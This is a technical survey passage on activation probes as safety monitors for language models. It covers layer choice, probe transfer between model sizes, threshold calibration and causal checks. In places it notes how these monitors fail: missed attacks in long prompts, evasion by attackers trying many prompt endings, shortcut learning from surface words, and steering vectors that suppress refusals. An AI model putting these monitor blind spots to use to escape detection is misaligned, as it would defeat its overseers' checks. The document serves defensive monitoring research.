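A monitor can avoid choosing a layer by reading every layer. Wu and Wei tested a probe of this kind, called CC++, which joins the vectors from every layer into one long vector and scores each token. It then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For the 7B model it has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as a probe on one layer. The probe is still tiny compared with the model, but storing its training activations also takes 28 times as much space.

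They compared it with a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token, again on truth judgement in Qwen2.5.

| Number of labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 | The single-layer probe is better at every model size, by up to 0.28 AUROC for the 72B model |
| 10,000 | CC++ takes the lead for the 14B, 32B and 72B models |
| About 32,000 | CC++ takes the lead for the four smaller models |
| 1,000,000 | CC++ is ahead by 0.08 for the 0.5B model, but by less than 0.005 for the 32B and 72B models |

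The all-layer probe has too many weights to fit reliably from few labels. With many labels, it helps small models most. For a large model, a well-chosen single layer can be almost as good.

CC++ reads more tokens as well as more layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the extra layers. In a separate test, Wu and Wei kept the probe on one layer but let it learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, this lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046 compared with reading only the last token. The extra tokens could therefore account for much of CC++'s advantage.

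Roy and colleagues tested the effect of layers more directly by using the same token throughout. Concatenating the vectors from all layers improved AUROC by only 0.3–0.8%, and averaging them lowered it by 1.2–2.1%. Averaging probably hurts because the same information can lie along different directions at different layers.

Reading a few neighbouring layers may be a useful compromise. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. The best single layer was layer 22, 61% of the way through, and using layers 21 to 25 together worked better still. Much of the improvement over reading the halfway layer came from choosing a better single layer.

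### The layer in Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues used a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash for their cyberattack probes. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Halfway is earlier than the best layer for truth in any Qwen2.5 model but close to the best layer for unsafe requests in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemini probes also detect a property of the request, so a middle layer is a reasonable choice.

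With the layer fixed, the error rate depended heavily on how a probe combined tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens had an error rate of 6.2% on the weighted test. The probe the researchers selected used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, gave more weight to the most informative tokens, and had an error rate of 2.6%. The rate was 2.0% when Gemini 2.5 Flash read every request. If developers have limited time, comparing ways to combine tokens could improve a monitor more than testing every layer.

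### When the data change

Developers usually choose the layer that scores best on examples similar to the training data. This can be misleading when the label can be predicted from words alone. Wu and Wei trained simple classifiers on 14 publicly available safety datasets, using only the presence of words and word pairs as input, and got AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe could do well on such data by detecting words typical of harmful requests, without tracking whether a request is harmful. The layer with the highest score might then be the one where those words are easiest to detect.

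Suppose a monitor reading layer 8 has an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar data because that layer represents particular words, while one reading layer 24 has 0.98 because that layer represents the purpose of the request. A developer going by these scores would choose layer 8. If attackers then used different words, the AUROC at layer 8 might fall to 0.60, while at layer 24 it fell only to 0.90. The gap of 0.01 on familiar data would not show which layer is safer to use.

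Carefully chosen training data can reduce this problem. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of the examples without sycophancy, the model agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had learned to detect agreement in general would get these wrong. They also tested their probes on new kinds of data. For example, they trained probes on claims about cities, translations and companies, then tested them on arithmetic claims. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer depended on both the behaviour and the data.

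The truth judgement test in the Qwen2.5 experiments was also harder than a test on familiar examples, because a probe trained on statements about one set of relations, such as where people were born, had to judge statements about others. The best layers are therefore less likely to depend on cues specific to one kind of fact, though the sentences were all short and simple.

Changing the layer will not solve every problem with new data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. The probes seem to have learned mostly what wrong answers look like in a particular dataset. The Gemini linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, probably because averaging over so many harmless tokens diluted the signal. The selected probe, which read the same layer, missed only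 3% of the attacks in long prompts. A search over layers using short prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

Developers can instead compare layers on a kind of data they left out of training, such as a new topic or a much longer prompt. They then need a separate set for the final test, because choosing the best of many layers on one dataset makes the result look better than it is. For a new model, they also have to decide whether to retrain the probe or transfer the old one.

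### Estimates that disappear before the last layer

In every Qwen2.5 model, the truth probe became less accurate after its best layer, so later layers evidently make this information harder to read. The drop in accuracy was smaller in the larger models. In the 72B model it was 0.018, which is still substantial relative to the error of about 0.06 at the best layer.

A language model might also overwrite a correct estimate, much as the chess network sometimes finds the right move in its middle layers and loses it later. The last layers might reflect the false statement the model is about to make, while a middle layer still represents the truth. A monitor could detect this conflict by comparing a middle layer with a late one.

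A linear probe that reads every layer can learn to compare an early estimate with a later one. If it gives a direction a positive weight at layer 20 and an equal negative weight at layer 40, its score depends on how much the activation along that direction drops between the two layers. To learn this, the probe needs training examples in which the estimate changes. It could also raise more false alarms, because a model may overwrite an early estimate simply to correct it using the rest of the sentence.

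A readable estimate may also have little influence on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layers for changing the model's behaviour by adding a probe's direction to the activations could come well before the layer where the probe best detected that behaviour. Edits to the last two layers of the Othello model had no effect. Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by moving the activations along their probe's direction, at six strengths in each of seven models, and corrected none.

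A monitor can still be useful if it reads information that the model no longer needs, as long as that information remains a reliable sign of the behaviour. But if developers also want to intervene, they may have to do so at an earlier layer than the one the monitor reads.

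## Does an audit of particular layers carry over to a model of another size?

Auditors who have tested a model at particular layers may want to reuse their findings on a larger one. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, a probe at layer 12 separates false statements from true ones, a score above 3 means "false", and changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's answers. Four parts of this audit might carry over to an 80-layer model:

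- The layer: some layer that corresponds to layer 12 is a good place to read.
- The direction: the probe's weights still separate false from true after a conversion to the larger model's coordinates.
- The threshold: a score of 3 is still the right cut-off.
- The causal claim: the larger model uses this information at the corresponding layer.

Good ranking in the new model does not show that the probe's threshold still works. The probe could rank every false statement above every true one and still flag everything, because all the scores are above the threshold of 3. Even a probe with a well-chosen threshold could read information that the model no longer uses.

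### Choosing the layer again

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They chose which layer to probe separately for each of three models by cross-validation, repeatedly training a probe on part of the labelled data and scoring it on the rest.

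| Model | Layers | Mean AUROC on six test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 0.916 |

The method works at all three sizes, but the results do not show that a layer chosen in one model carries over to another, because the researchers searched for the layer again in each model. In the 70B model they used layer 31. The same layer index in the 8B model would be the second-to-last layer, and the same relative depth would be layer 12. Matching its distance from the output is impossible, because layer 31 is 49 layers from the end and the 8B model has only 32 layers.

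A retrained probe probably does not need exactly the right layer. In the 70B model, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested ten depths in each of three models with 32 or 48 layers. The AUROC for a given concept and model varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths to seven-eighths of the way through the network.

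### Carrying a direction through a map

A probe's weights make sense only in the coordinates of the model it was trained on. To use them in another model, researchers run both models on the same unlabelled texts, record the activations at one layer of each, and fit a map from model A to model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

A steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, goes through this map directly. If h_A changes by δ, then h_B changes by Mδ, and the constant c cancels out. A probe instead computes a score, w · h_A. To get the same score from model B's activations, we need a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + e, which gives

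w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · e

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw. Suppose both models have the same two features, but the first is twice as large in model B. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) to offset the doubling. The two rules give the same vector only if the map is a pure rotation.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then trained two maps between these layers together, one in each direction, with a penalty if mapping a vector to the other model and back changed it.

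| Models (number of layers) | Layer in the smaller model | Best match in the larger model | Same layer index | Same relative depth | Same distance from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (6) and 160M (12) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2 Small (12) and Medium (24) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B (26) and 9B (42) | 20 | 33 | 20 | 32 | 36 |

Relative depth comes within two layers of every match, but no rule predicts all three exactly.

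In the Pythia pair, a probe trained on the smaller model worked on the larger one without retraining. Averaged over eight classification datasets, its accuracy was similar to that of a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors were less reliable. In the Gemma pair, vectors that make a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and vectors for formatting instructions gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues also found in GPT-2 that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety audits mostly concern meaning, so a good average result is weak evidence that any particular concept will transfer.

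Sudakov and colleagues used MATCHA, their learned many-to-many layer map, to transfer a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions from one model to another. Between models of similar size, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 when they paired layers by relative depth. When they mapped a larger model's activations to a smaller model, the advantage shrank to 0.004. These scores may be low mainly because of the task, since probes that Roy and colleagues trained directly on each model reached only about 0.67 on similar questions. MATCHA had a clearer advantage with steering vectors that suppress refusals. On three sets of harmful requests, the vectors it transferred made models comply more often than those transferred by any of the other methods.

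### Better alignment, worse transfer

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) also tested probes carried from one model to another, using 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. They took activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers and fitted a rotation between each pair using 600 unlabelled sentences. Their probe was the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The table shows the results for 12 of the pairs.

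| What the probe detects | Model's own probe (AUROC) | Carried probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe prompts among safe ones that look similar | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True answers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Each carried probe was scored by how much it kept of the above-chance score of the model's own probe. For example, if chance is 0.50, the model's own probe scores 0.90 and the carried one scores 0.86, the carried probe keeps 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90%. Carried probes kept between 94% and 99.5% on the first three tasks, and 86% on true answers.

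The last task differs from the others because its labels depend on the model. Whether a request is harmful does not change between models, but one model may give in to a user where another does not. On prompts where the user's view went against both models' usual answers, the two models behaved the same way only 70% of the time, and this disagreement accounted for almost all of the loss. Even a perfect copy of the old probe would still predict the old model's behaviour, so an audit of deception or sycophancy needs new labels from the new model.

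Carried probes also did worse than the model's own probes against attackers who could try 20 different endings for a prompt. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the carried probes caught 50% of these attacks and the model's own caught 83%. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, the carried probes' AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.76. The models' own probes, when trained on short prompts, scored only 0.77 on these documents, so the change in length seems to have caused most of the drop.

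Probes transferred less well through maps that matched the two models' activations more closely. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression and several neural networks predicted the other model's activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the rotation. But probes transferred with the rotation had an average AUROC of 0.89 on the first four tasks, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the other maps.

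Alpman and Altun trace this to what the flexible maps optimise. Ridge regression is fitted to reduce the total error on ordinary sentences, and 97% of the variation in those sentences lay along a quarter of the directions. The fitted map kept these directions at 88% of their strength but shrank the least variable quarter to 12%. For difficult mathematics, about 40% of the probe's weight lay outside the most variable quarter, so the shrinking that improved the map's average fit also distorted the probe. A rotation preserves the relative sizes of all directions. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, also found that a rotation worked best for transferring labelled concepts from Gemma 2 2B to other models.

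A probe carried over from another model seems to depend more on the choice of layer than one trained on the model itself. When Alpman and Altun probed the models at 50% of their depth instead of 60%, a shift of three to five layers, the AUROC for true answers fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the models' own probes and from 0.82 to 0.67 for the carried probes. Their models have 32 to 48 layers, so we do not know how well a probe would carry over from a 32-layer model to an 80-layer one.

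If the labelled texts are still available, retraining the probes is usually better. The carried probes were only about as good as new ones trained on a small number of labelled examples, from about 4 for unsafe prompts to 57 for mathematics.

### Why the threshold needs new data

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can keep its full AUROC while its old threshold becomes useless. In the equation for carrying a probe, the term w · e adds the same amount to every score without changing their order. The scale can change too. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of an activation vector was about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B.

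Rescaling the scores does not fully solve the problem, because thresholds also depend on the data. Alpman and Altun used prompts from a dataset about attempts to override a model's instructions to set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the carried probes flagged 31% of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. The models' own probes flagged 27%, so most of the error came from changing the data rather than the model. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that, even within one model, a probe's scores matched the true labels better on some datasets than on others.

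When Alpman and Altun instead set the threshold on half of the harmless lookalikes and tested it on the other half, the false-alarm rate was 5%, as intended. At that setting, the carried probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and the models' own probes caught 86%. But with only 125 prompts to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate was above 10% in the worst 5% of cases.

### Where a model can be read and where it can be changed

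The claim that a model uses a direction is harder to carry over to another model than the direction itself. In the mathematics task, the carried-over probe scored nearly the same as the model's own probe, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.13. A carried-over probe can therefore succeed by detecting something related to what the model's own probe detects, and its success does not show that the model uses the carried-over direction.

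Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering within each model. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% as much effect as steering along the difference between the class averages. They chose steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

They then transferred the probes and steering vectors between the three models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. These percentages measure different things, though, and the 12 comparisons are not independent because they share the same three models. The researchers used ridge regression to map between models, which may have weakened some directions.

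The choice of layer matters much more for steering than for reading. The table shows their results for truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one.

| Layer (counted from 0) | Probe AUROC | Steering effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 |
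| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

A probe still works well at layer 28, where steering has almost no effect. Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength separately at each layer, so the effects are not exactly comparable. But the same method changed sentiment strongly at layer 28, so it does not weaken all steering at late layers. In Qwen3.5 9B, which also has 32 layers, steering for truthfulness worked best at layer 14 instead of layer 10, so auditors cannot tell where to intervene from the number of layers alone.

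### Repeating a 32-layer audit on an 80-layer model

The following procedure is an inference from this evidence, not an established protocol. It starts from the audit described above, which uses a truth probe at layer 12 of a 32-layer model.

1. Find the candidate layers. Layer 12 corresponds to layer 12 of the larger model if the layer index stays the same, layer 30 if relative depth does, and layer 60 if the distance from the output does.

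2. Search around them. The candidates are so far apart that auditors should cover the whole network, for example by retraining the probe at layer 12 and at every fifth layer, then at every layer within four of the best one. This takes about 25 probes. If each vector has 8,192 numbers of two bytes, storing the last token's activations for 10,000 prompts takes about 13 gigabytes for all 80 layers, so a probe on the last token can simply try every layer. A probe that reads 500 tokens per prompt would need 500 times as much space, and the shorter search then saves a lot.

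3. Set a new threshold. Auditors need harmless examples from the model's actual use that they did not use to train the probe or choose the layer. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 leaves only about ten examples above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

4. Test the causal claim again. Auditors can change the activations at the three candidate layers, at the best layer for reading and at several layers between them, then check whether the answers change as predicted. They should also edit runs of neighbouring layers, because later layers may restore what a single edit removed.

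The last step needs a comparison with random directions that disturb unrelated text as much as the tested direction does. When Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama 3.1 8B toward "unknown", it declined to answer an additional 44% of the questions it had got wrong with low confidence. Steering in a random direction made it decline an additional 7%. Without the comparison, an increase of that size could have looked like a small causal effect.

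Suppose the new probe works best at layer 38, while edits change the answers at layers 22 to 34 but not at layer 38. The auditors can use layer 38 for monitoring, but they can make the causal claim only for the earlier layers. If no edit changes the answers, the probe may still be a useful monitor, but the auditors have no evidence that the larger model uses the information.

### When the first audit found nothing

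A negative finding at one layer is the weakest basis for conclusions about a model of another size. Auditors can show that a model represents a variable by finding one layer where a probe works on new data, but to show that it doesn't, they would have to rule out every layer and every form the variable could take. If a probe finds nothing at layers 12, 30 and 60 of an 80-layer model, 77 layers remain untested.

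Such a finding can be misleading even in the original model. If auditors steered Llama 3.1 8B only at layer 28, they could conclude that its answers do not depend on its internal representation of truth, even though steering at layer 10 has about 40 times the effect. A probe can also fail at every layer because its labels do not match the model's own categories, as happened with probes for black and white discs in Othello.

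A larger model may also represent something that the smaller one does not. Chen and colleagues used a linear map to convert activations from Gemma 2 2B into activations for the 9B model, then ran the 9B model's remaining layers on them. The loss was 39% higher than the 9B model's usual loss, whereas mapping in the opposite direction gave a loss only 8% higher than the 2B model's. The smaller model's activations probably lack some of the information that the larger model uses, although the linear map may also fail to convert some of the information they do contain.

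Auditors can make a negative finding more informative by testing every layer and reporting how large an effect they could have missed. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a measured AUROC of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.58. Auditors can also train the same kind of probe on a variable that the model is known to represent. If that probe fails too, the method may be at fault, and the audit provides little evidence about either model.
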